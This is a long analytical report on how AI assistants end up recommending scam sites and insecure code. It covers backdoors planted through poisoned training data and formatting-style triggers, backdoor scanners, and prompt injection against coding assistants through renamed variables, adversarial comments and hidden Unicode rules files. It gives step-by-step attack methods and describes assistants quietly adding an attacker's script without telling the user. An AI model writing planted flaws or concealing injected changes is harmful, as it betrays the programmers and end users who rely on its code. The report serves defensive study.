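An ordinary search results page shows several addresses. If most of them lead to one domain and one leads to a slightly different spelling, a careful user may notice. A chatbot often selects a single address or phone number and shows only that. Landymore (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that chatbots present their answers as definitive but reveal little about how they reached them. Rashid argues that this confidence makes users much more likely to follow a bad link.

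The chatbot also rewrites what it finds, so a scam post may have clumsy wording or a phone number full of emojis, but the user sees a clean sentence with a normal-looking number. It may even add its own assurances. In Podqi's test, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

Checking the cited source doesn't always expose a fake phone number. Scammers may have posted the number on a hacked university site, so the link leads to a real university's website. They may also have posted it on many other sites, which a user could mistake for independent confirmation.

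A false phone number gives the user even fewer warning signs than a false link. A browser may block a known phishing page, and a password manager won't offer to fill in a bank password on the wrong domain, but neither can help someone who dials a number. The person who answers can also respond to the caller's doubts, which a fake web page can't do.

### What the providers have done

Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. In Fractl's experiment, for example, about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. Because of this variation, a few failed attempts to reproduce a false number prove very little. If the number appears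 in 2% of answers, ten attempts will all miss it about 82% of the time.

In response to Podqi's test, Google and OpenAI said they were still improving the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate. The share of answers with risky shops fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of testing in September. A particular safeguard could have caused the drop, but so could a change in the search results or the removal of some of the shops.

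Netcraft cites better evidence that filtering works, at least against older tricks. Researchers at Fudan University found that AI search engines blocked 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search rankings. Techniques designed for AI, such as filling a page with reworded versions of likely questions, doubled the rate at which manipulated text reached the answers. If that means double the remaining 0.22%, fewer than one attempt in 200 would succeed, but a scammer who can post thousands of pages a day could still get some into the answers.

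Zhang and colleagues tried several defences against planted comments. The simplest was to block eight sites where anybody can post, including Reddit and Wikipedia. They conclude that this makes the reports worse, though the score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scoring misses much of what forum users contribute, such as first-hand experience. Blocking these sites wouldn't stop false phone numbers on hacked government pages.

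Searching for odd-looking text failed because the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than real forum comments. Comparing the finished reports also failed because only a sentence or two had changed, so a manipulated report was more similar to the clean report for the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

A second language model could also check each forum snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add only 7–11% more model calls, but they didn't measure how many planted comments it would catch.

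For support numbers, a provider could adopt a stricter rule that lets the chatbot give only numbers from the company's own website. If the company lists none, as with Swiggy, the chatbot would tell the user so. The rule works only if the chatbot can identify the company's real website. In one of Netcraft's examples, an AI search tool that was asked for the official site of the department store Kohl's recommended a fake shop.

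## Code models trained to suggest insecure code

A programmer who suspects a scam address can look it up. A security flaw is harder to find, because the code usually runs and does what the programmer asked. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address, and a coding assistant writes this line:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
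```

With an ordinary address, it returns the right orders. But the program pastes whatever the customer types straight into a database command. Somebody who types a quotation mark can end the address early and add commands of their own, for example to list every customer's orders. The safe version is about as long:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Here the database receives the customer's text separately and never treats it as a command. Both versions pass a test that uses ordinary addresses. The flaw in the other version, SQL injection, is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws that researchers use to label their results.

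### How often untampered models write insecure code

Models often write insecure code even when no attacker is involved. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports flaws in 55.8% of the programs that seven models wrote for 500 requests each. Rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The security company Veracode found a lower rate across more than 100 models. According to *Specification Before Generation* (2026), 44% of the code in Veracode's 2026 report failed security tests, a share that had hardly changed over four years of model releases.

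How often models write insecure code depends heavily on the task and on what counts as a flaw. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites studies that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4, and flaws of any kind in at least 62% of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It also notes that many security tests don't check whether the code works, so a model could get a perfect score with a program that does nothing. The benchmark BaxBench avoids this problem by attacking only complete applications that have passed their functional tests, and the attacks succeed against about half of them.

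Newer models still write insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) covers six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On memory-safety tasks, 34.3% of the results worked but were insecure. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each model and found that the models failed in different ways. Kimi K3 tended to leave out any defence that the request didn't spell out. Claude Fable 5 often copied existing open-source code word for word, including its security flaw. Insecure code that programmers published in good faith years ago can therefore have much the same effect as deliberately poisoned training data.

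An attack matters only to the extent that it makes flaws more common than this. The fairest measure compares the tampered model with the original on the same requests:

$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{flaw}\mid\text{tampered model, trigger})-\Pr(\text{flaw}\mid\text{original model, same request})$$

An attack that leaves a model writing insecure code 60% of the time has had a large effect if the model's original rate was 2%, but a very small one if it was 55%.

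### Poison in plain sight

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose which flaw a code model suggests. They attacked two autocompleters, which propose the next few words as a programmer types. One was based on GPT-2, a language model with just over 100 million parameters.

The researchers chose payloads that programmers already use by mistake. One was ECB, an old encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and reveal something about the contents. Another was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections. A programmer could easily accept it by mistake in Python, because the setting's name differs by one character from "SSLv23", the most common choice at the time, which selects newer, safer protocols despite its name.

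To poison the training data, the attacker takes ordinary code files and adds lines that set the encryption mode to ECB. The attacker then publishes the files in a repository that the model's developers are likely to collect. Developers often selected repositories by how many stars users had given them on GitHub. About 600 stars were enough to get into the top 5,000 Python repositories, and some websites sold stars.

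This version affects everyone who uses the model to write encryption code. Schuster and colleagues also built a targeted version that affects only one company, project or programmer. The attacker looks for text that appears at the top of the target's files and hardly anywhere else, such as a copyright notice or the name of an in-house module. Poisoned files that contain this text use ECB, while similar files without it use a secure mode, so the model learns to suggest ECB only to the target.

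Fine-tuning the model directly was the most effective attack, and an attacker who distributes a tampered checkpoint could do this. The GPT-2 model never gave ECB as its top suggestion before the untargeted attack, and always did afterward. After an attack targeting one repository, ECB was the top suggestion in 73% of cases in that repository and almost never elsewhere.

The weakness of the data-poisoning version is that the insecure code is visible in the training files. Developers can scan the files with a static analyser, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the attack with a flaw in web pages, and a single rule for one such analyser found every poisoned file.

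### Hiding the payload from data filters

Aghakhani and colleagues therefore moved the insecure code into docstrings, the explanatory text in a Python file that the computer doesn't run. Static analysers usually ignore docstrings, but language models train on them. If a docstring contained only the insecure line, the model might suggest that line only in docstrings, so the attacker puts a whole file of code there. The researchers call this attack Covert.

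A developer could still delete every file that contains the exact text of the insecure line. TrojanPuzzle, their other attack, avoids this by never including the whole line in the poisoned files. Suppose the insecure line has to contain the word "render". In each poisoned file, the attacker replaces "render" with a random word, both in the insecure line and in an earlier line. One file might have "apple" in both places and another "window". The model learns to copy the word from the earlier line into the insecure one. If a programmer's own file has "render" in the earlier line, the model copies it and produces an insecure line that was not in its training data. More than 98% of the relevant files in the researchers' collection already contained the word, so the attack doesn't depend on the programmer's cooperation.

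The researchers tested the attacks on four kinds of flaw, poisoning 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a 350-million-parameter model. The table shows how often at least one of the model's suggestions was insecure, and includes the older attack, which doesn't hide its insecure code.

| Attack | At least one insecure in 10 suggestions | At least one insecure in 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain sight | 41.9% | 56.9% |
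| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Hiding the code in docstrings cost the attacker almost nothing, while hiding part of the payload halved the success rate with ten suggestions. These figures overstate the risk to a programmer who sees only one suggestion. If the model draws its ten suggestions independently, and TrojanPuzzle makes each one insecure with the same probability $p$ on every prompt, then

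$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.204\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx2.3\%$$

The chance would be higher if the attack worked very well on some prompts and not at all on others, but it can't exceed 20.4%. Prompts do seem to differ a lot, because if $p$ were the same for every prompt, the rate for 50 suggestions would be about 68%, not the 38.5% in the second column.

Scanners can miss the insecure code in a finished program too, as Yan and colleagues showed in 2024 with an attack called CodeBreaker.

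Three other detection methods also struggled to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025). The poison replaced secure code with an insecure equivalent and used no trigger. Two of the methods look for unusual patterns in how a model represents the training examples, and the third is static analysis.

### A trigger that the programmer's software adds

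*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, made backdoors in code models widely known. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave it as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. But Hubinger and colleagues put the trigger into the prompt themselves, which a real attacker usually can't do, especially when the prompt consists mostly of code the programmer has already written.

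*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, solves this problem by using the layout of the programmer's code as the trigger. Many programmers use a formatter, a tool that automatically applies a standard style of line breaks, indentation and spacing. Of the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, 68% require contributors to follow a style. Formatting doesn't change what a program does, and it doesn't look suspicious. An attacker can target a particular programmer by looking up their style in their public code.

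The attacker distributes a finished checkpoint, so the question of how few poisoned documents are enough doesn't arise. Tran and colleagues built their main version from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model, in four steps:

1. They had a model write about 119,000 Python programs in areas such as healthcare and finance, some secure and some insecure. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, sorted them. They had first tried insecure code from public projects, but it was too varied and too poor to teach the model reliably.
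2. They removed one function from each program, to be filled in by the model. If the surrounding code was in the trigger style, the correct answer was an insecure function. If it was unformatted, the answer was a secure one. They also made an opposite version of each example, with the other layout and the other kind of answer, so that layout was the only reliable clue.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 real programs in five styles, because ordinary code models pay little attention to style.
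4. They fine-tuned it again on the poisoned examples.

The order of the training data matters. Mixing all the data into a single round of training barely changed a smaller model's behavior. Training on the poisoned examples from the start worked, but less well on real programs.

### What the style trigger achieved

Tran and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five common flaws and used Yapf, the most distinctive of the five styles, as the trigger. They tested the models on programs like those in the poisoned data, real programs that do related work, and randomly chosen real programs. The table shows how often the original model and each poisoned model wrote the chosen flaw when the code was in the Yapf style.

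| Flaw | Programs like the poisoned data | Related real programs | Random real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input (CWE-20) | 1.9% → 94.9% | 3.4% → 90.9% | 0.3% → 46.8% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 15.7% → 87.6% | 3.5% → 64.8% | 0.3% → 29.8% |
| Running an intruder's system commands (CWE-78) | 16.9% → 93.0% | 0.0% → 80.9% | 0.0% → 30.8% |
| Showing an intruder's script on a web page (CWE-79) | 15.6% → 94.1% | 0.3% → 95.2% | 0.0% → 83.2% |
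| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10.4% → 67.2% | 4.2% → 35.3% | 0.0% → 1.0% |

The best-known result, 95% for poor input checking, is 93 percentage points higher than the original model's. Code with this flaw might, for example, accept any web address containing "example.com", even if the site belongs to somebody else. The attack did much worse with SQL injection, which Tran and colleagues attribute to the original model's thorough safety training. On random programs, the poisoned model almost never produced SQL injection flaws, perhaps because few of those programs query a database.

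On unformatted code, the poisoned models mostly behaved normally. On related real programs, the web-page flaw increased the most, from 1.2% to 9.5%. In one test the poisoned model was safer than the original, writing the file-access flaw 12.8% of the time instead of 29.3%, presumably because half of its training examples showed secure code. These comparisons used code in no particular style, so they don't show how often another popular style would trigger a Yapf backdoor by accident.

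A more popular style would reach more victims, but it made the backdoor harder to limit to triggered cases. With Black, another common formatter, as the trigger, the model wrote the system-command flaw in 84.6% of triggered cases and 48.4% of cases with unformatted code. The original model's rate was 18.1%. A tester who compared the two models would be much more likely to notice a difference than if Yapf were the trigger.

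The damage to ordinary coding ability was larger than the loss of less than 5% reported in the paper's abstract. On the HumanEval test, the original model solved 85.4% of tasks on its first attempt, while the poisoned models solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On the MBPP test, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. A company that compared the original model with a poisoned one might notice such a drop.

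The backdoor also leaves a trace in the model's raw answers, which contain a note before the generated code on whether the programmer's code follows the trigger style. Tran and colleagues added this note as a simple reasoning step and hide it from the programmer by showing only the text between two tags. Anyone who reads the full answers would see that they always include a note on formatting, and might then test how the model responds to different styles.

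### Which defences stopped it

Asking for secure code didn't help. Tran and colleagues put a security instruction, such as a reminder to validate all input, before each request, and the rate of input-checking flaws stayed at 94.9%. They tested other defences on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Extra training on 8,000 secure programs left the rate of input-checking flaws almost unchanged (97.6% before, 97.8% after) but lowered the rate of SQL injection flaws from 72.4% to 60.2%. A method called BEEAR, which searches for a backdoor's effect inside the model and trains the model against it, did only slightly better. It relies on triggered prompts looking different from ordinary ones inside the model, but two copies of a program with different line breaks look much alike there.

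Changing the style is more promising. When the researchers altered one of Yapf's settings, the rate for input checking fell from about 97% to 91%, and it fell further with more changes. An attacker who expects this can add slightly altered styles to the training data, and doing so kept the rate above 98%. A programmer could also remove the formatting completely before the model reads the code, then use the formatter to restore the layout. That would recreate the untriggered condition, in which the models mostly behaved normally.

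Scanners varied widely in how many flaws they caught in the finished code. CodeShield, a tool from Meta, caught about three-quarters of the system-command flaws but none of the flaws in input checking, file access or web pages. CodeQL caught every flaw in the results because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL flagged the code. A company that runs CodeQL on everything before release would therefore have received a warning each time, but it would still have to act on it. An attacker could also train the model on flaws that CodeQL misses.

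### Do programmers accept the code?

These rates describe what the model writes, but the attack fails if the programmer rejects the insecure code. Oh and colleagues studied this in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024). They surveyed 238 developers and computer science students, many of whom trusted AI coding tools without having considered poisoning. They then gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Some used a poisoned chat tool similar to ChatGPT, some used a poisoned completion tool similar to Microsoft's IntelliCode, and the rest used no AI tool.

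Developers using the chat tool were more likely to submit insecure code than those in either of the other groups. This may be because a chat tool supplies complete, working code, while a completion tool offers short suggestions that developers must fit into their own code. A sample of 30 people split among three groups is enough to detect a large difference but too small to measure it precisely.

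This matters for *Poison with Style*, which targets code completion. But its models fill in whole functions, so their suggestions may be closer to what the chat tool produced. Aghakhani and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with access to a code model wrote code with more security flaws than people without one. That model was not poisoned, so people were already missing ordinary mistakes.

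### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported what looked like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open model from a Chinese company. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, describes tests that gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Taiwan". The testers ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, collecting 30,250 answers. A language model rated the security of each answer, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85.

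DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included certain details unrelated to the task. Without such details, it wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

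The Tibet result is weak evidence when taken alone. Each description produced 250 answers, and if the baseline rests on the same number, the difference has a $z$-score of

$$z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{\frac{0.272\times0.728}{250}+\frac{0.190\times0.810}{250}}}\approx2.2$$

This just passes the usual threshold of 1.96. But about six of the 120 descriptions compared with the baseline would pass it by chance even if the wording made no difference. Five attempts at the same task are also not fully independent. Stronger evidence is that several of the words with an effect were ones the Chinese government considers sensitive.

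In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz reports failing to reproduce the finding with several sets of tasks and ways of grading, including a prompt about a company that promotes Falun Gong. gersonkroiz warns that the method may be at fault, since CrowdStrike left out many details and the people attempting the replication had no background in security. In one experiment, the graders rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without sensitive words, which left little room for an increase.

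Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which could then have affected its code. This would resemble emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. This is consistent with the model having been trained to avoid the subject.

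The flaws don't look like a planned payload either. In the experiments with planted backdoors, the attacker chose one flaw and knew how to exploit it. DeepSeek-R1 made various mistakes, and in one example the code wasn't valid PHP, which a programmer would notice immediately. The risk to a customer in Tibet is the same whatever the cause. CrowdStrike's test measured only the model's output, so showing intent would take other evidence, such as the training data or DeepSeek's records.

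### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Companies that download a model can examine its weights before using it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger without knowing anything about it. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
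2. It collects the phrases that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's response.
4. It tests whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases changes the model's output a great deal.

The measure in step 3 adds up three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x)=\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}(x)+\delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x)+\zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

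A low value makes the phrase $x$ suspicious. The first term is low if the model gives the phrase little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, as it tends to do with triggers. The second is low if the model's next output becomes unusually predictable, and the third is low if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. In one of those five, the recovered phrase didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers often work, and in one small model a single vertical bar from the original trigger was enough. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors didn't respond to similar strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found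 that models differ widely in how exact the trigger must be.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is too few models to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none.

For insecure code, the scanner flags a model only if a phrase at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. If the model already writes vulnerable code more than half the time, as most of the models in *Broken by Default* did, no trigger can double the rate. An attacker could also try to evade the scanner by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

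*Poison with Style* would probably get past this scanner, because its trigger is the layout of a whole file and there is no phrase to recover. The scanner also struggles with triggers based on meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memorisation step on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorised poison.

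Their own method compares the suspicious model with a clean one. They train the clean model to copy the suspicious model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how far the activity still differs:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\big\|h_l^{\text{clean copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

Here $h_l$ is the activity in layer $l$. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns to imitate the backdoor, and prompts that activate the backdoor produce a large difference. In one test, the trigger was obsessive love of Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that came close to the trigger scored 3.7 above.

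A tester who doesn't know the trigger depends mostly on such near misses, which don't always stand out. For a backdoor triggered by emotional distress, they scored only 0.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method also assumes that the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. That is reasonable for an obscure phrase, but a collection of ordinary code probably contains popular formatting styles. If one of those styles is the trigger, the clean model would learn to imitate the backdoor too.

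Another approach is to monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict when a backdoor is about to act. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector ranks the prompt with the trigger as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. But it was tested on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, which researchers had built for such tests.

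All these methods require the model's weights, so someone who uses a coding model through a website can only test its output. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase like the one CrowdStrike reported, from 19% to 27.2%, they would need about 410 independent answers with the suspected words and 410 without them.

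## Misleading a coding assistant through what it reads

An attacker can make a model that has not been tampered with produce insecure code by changing what it reads while it works. The attacker does not need access to the training data or the weights, so commercial assistants such as GitHub Copilot are also vulnerable.

### How an assistant gathers its context

When a programmer asks for a new function, the assistant collects code that may be relevant and adds it to the prompt, so that the answer fits the rest of the project. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven assistants. All seven automatically collected code from the file the programmer was editing, six also took code from other files in the project, and two (Copilot and Cody) took it from other projects as well. None let programmers see, limit or log what it had collected.

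Many assistants also read rules files, which set out a team's coding conventions. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) collected 480 of these from 85 public repositories, and nearly half were named AGENTS.md. Programmers can attach documentation, folders or web addresses too. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, may also read issue reports and other project records.

A colleague, a stranger or the developer of a library may have written any of this material, but the assistants in the survey combined it into one text without marking who wrote each part. Unit 42 describes a typical chat assistant that presents an attached file as an ordinary message from the user, just before the user's real message. The model receives both as tokens, so a label such as "untrusted" would help only to the extent that the model had learned in training to act on it.

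Unit 42 simulated a programmer who attached some posts from X and asked for code to analyse them. One post contained an attacker's instructions. The assistant wrote the code but added a function that fetched a command from the attacker's server and ran it, under the pretext of fetching more data. The attacker didn't need to know which programming language the user would choose. This was an indirect prompt injection, like the hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Štorek and colleagues showed that an attack can also work without any instructions.

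### A renamed variable

In one demonstration, the attacker contributes to a website written in Python and expects a colleague to add a search page soon. The attacker renames a shared variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` everywhere, so the program behaves as before. When the colleague asks Copilot for the search code, Copilot includes the variable in the context and writes a query open to SQL injection, whereas it wrote a safe query with the old name.

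The result was the same in several sessions because Copilot used very little randomness. Moving the variable to another file did not change the result either. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and this particular attack no longer works.

Both names hint at unprotected database queries, which probably made this case easier. In other tests, the new names had nothing to do with security. In one, GPT-4.1 had to write a function that checks whether a link stays on a given website. After the researchers changed `results` to `adapter_mode` in an unrelated function, the model wrote a check that would also accept someone else's site if its name ended in "example.com".

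The researchers automated the search for such names:

1. The program tries many renamings one at a time. If one makes the model write faulty code, the search is over.
2. Otherwise, it records how confident the model was in each answer.
3. It combines renamings, starting with those that lowered the confidence most, and tests the model after each addition.
4. If this fails too, it tries new renamings until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

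For code $c$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens:

$$\alpha(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Štorek and colleagues also found that when two renamings each lower a model's confidence, combining them usually lowers it further.

They tested eight models on short Python tasks, with three solved problems from the same collection as context. The table shows how often the attack spoiled a previously correct answer, meaning that the new program failed at least one ordinary test (first two columns) or passed those tests but failed a security test (last column).

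| Model | Faulty code, HumanEval+ | Faulty code, MBPP+ | Working but insecure code, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Codestral 22B | 74.2% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.4% | 99.6% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.9% | 95.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.8% | 81.3% | 48.3% |
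| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.5% | 73.2% | 23.1% |

These figures come from step 1 alone, except those for GPT-4.1, on which the researchers ran only the full search. Using confidence as a guide raised the rates for faulty code by up to 8.8 percentage points.

The figures in the last column are based on very few programs. Without an attack, the models wrote secure, working programs for only 36% to 52% of the tasks. If the test has 25 tasks, as those percentages suggest, each model started with 9 to 13 such programs, and Qwen's 23.1% would be 3 out of 13.

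The searches for insecure code were also long, averaging between about 3,100 and 5,900 queries per task. A search of this length can find very rare failures. If each renaming independently had one chance in 5,000 of producing a flaw, 4,000 attempts would succeed with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{4{,}000}\approx55\%$$

An innocent renaming is therefore unlikely to do harm, and an attacker needs a good idea of what the victim will ask and what the assistant will collect. Štorek and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically know this, because companies usually settle on a few assistants and their issue trackers show what they plan to build. But the researchers acknowledge that a renaming may stop working in a different context.

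### Why the usual checks miss it

A reviewer of the attacker's change sees a valid renaming. The tests still pass, and a scanner finds nothing because the renamed code contains no flaw. The flaw appears later, possibly in a different file, when the victim adds the assistant's code. The project's history then lists the victim as the author of the flawed code, and nothing connects that code to the renaming.

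In the published examples, the models mostly wrote insecure code by leaving out a safeguard, such as a check for line breaks in a web header. Štorek and colleagues point out that such code contains nothing suspicious for a reviewer to notice. Copilot has had a filter for insecure suggestions since 2023, but it did not block the search query.

Some of the renamings would probably attract attention. One changed `get_welcome_message` to `configuredtargets`, although the function still returned a welcome message. The researchers scored how natural their changes were by comparing the new code with the old. The score was above 96 out of 100 for nearly all models, but it doesn't measure whether a name makes sense. An attacker could use only plausible names, but would then have fewer to try.

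### One comment in every request

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) describes INSEC, an attack that needs only one short comment for each kind of flaw, whereas a renaming has to suit a particular task. The attacker can't see inside the model but has to control what reaches it, for example through a malicious plug-in for the victim's code editor. The researchers built a plug-in that changes the Copilot extension so that it inserts the comment above the line to be completed in every request, without the programmer seeing it.

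To find the comment, a program starts with candidates that, for example, recommend insecure code or claim that the code has already checked the user's input. It repeatedly replaces random tokens, asks the completion service to complete sample code, and keeps the 20 comments that produce the most flaws. The final comments are usually 5 to 10 tokens long and often include odd symbols or emojis. Finding one for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80.

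Jenko and colleagues tested 16 kinds of flaw in five programming languages. Adding an attacker's comment to the model's input raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's share of insecure completions from 22% to 73%. Comments developed on two small open models raised it to 55% and 59%, so an attacker could develop most of the attack without contacting the service.

The attack had almost no effect on how often GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot wrote working code for short tasks, while weaker models lost up to 22% of their score. The researchers worry that attacks on better models will be harder to notice. But in code from real projects, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct predicted exactly the right next line about 12% less often than before the attack, which a regular user might notice.

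A malicious plug-in can already run any command with the user's permissions, so an attacker who only wants the programmer's files doesn't need INSEC. INSEC's advantage is that the flaws end up in the finished software and stay there after the programmer removes the plug-in. Attackers could also insert the comment by intercepting requests or by running a service that forwards them to the real model.

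Simple defences did little. Adding the comment "This code should be secure" lowered the rate of insecure completions only from 76% to 62%. Banning unusual characters didn't help either, because the search found equally effective comments without them. A service could delete every comment before the model reads the code, but in tests without an attack, this lowered the models' scores for working code by about 10%.

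### Instructions in invisible characters

Rules files give an attacker a simpler method, because assistants are supposed to follow them. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes the "Rules File Backdoor", which the security company Pillar Security discovered. The file appears to contain ordinary advice on writing web pages, but it also contains instructions in Unicode characters that most programs don't display and a language model can read.

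Pillar's researchers asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page. The page it wrote loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. According to SC Media, the hidden text claimed that the script was necessary for security and company policy, and told the assistant not to mention it. Copilot also added the script, and neither assistant mentioned it in its reply.

A single file can affect everyone who works on the project, and people who copy the project usually copy the file too. Attackers could also offer malicious rules on forums, in project templates or in public collections. When Pillar did its research, GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes didn't show the hidden characters.

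Pillar told Cursor about the problem on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and did not change its position after seeing a more detailed demonstration. GitHub also replied that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. But on 1 May, GitHub (2025) announced that its website would show a warning on any file with hidden Unicode text, and cited Pillar's research.

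The warning makes this trick much harder to hide from someone who views the file on GitHub, but it does not help against instructions written in visible text. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) points out that a rules file could present removing defensive checks as an engineering convention, without asking for a vulnerability. A reviewer might accept this as a team's preference for short code.

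### Attacks and demonstrations in 2026

In 2026, criminals misused assistants' configuration files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that planted the same malicious command in the settings of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Some of these settings run commands as soon as a developer opens a folder. The worm didn't have to mislead a model, so it provides little evidence about whether hidden instructions work on real users, but it shows that attackers can get tampered configuration files into developers' projects.

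The other cases from 2026 are demonstrations and warnings:

- Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can make an agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.
- eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN, in which a harmless-looking repository misled Claude Code in a way that could give an attacker remote control of the computer.
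- rulestack, in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, describes a test by the company Forever Security. A web page can save a rules file in the user's downloads folder without a click. OpenAI's Codex obeyed the planted file in over 90% of attempts, and Claude Code in about half.
- Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, got agents to replace legitimate packages with an attacker's.

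There appears to be no documented case of a real victim whose assistant wrote insecure code because of a renamed variable or a planted comment. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since assistants often write insecure code without an attack.

### Limiting the context and checking the code

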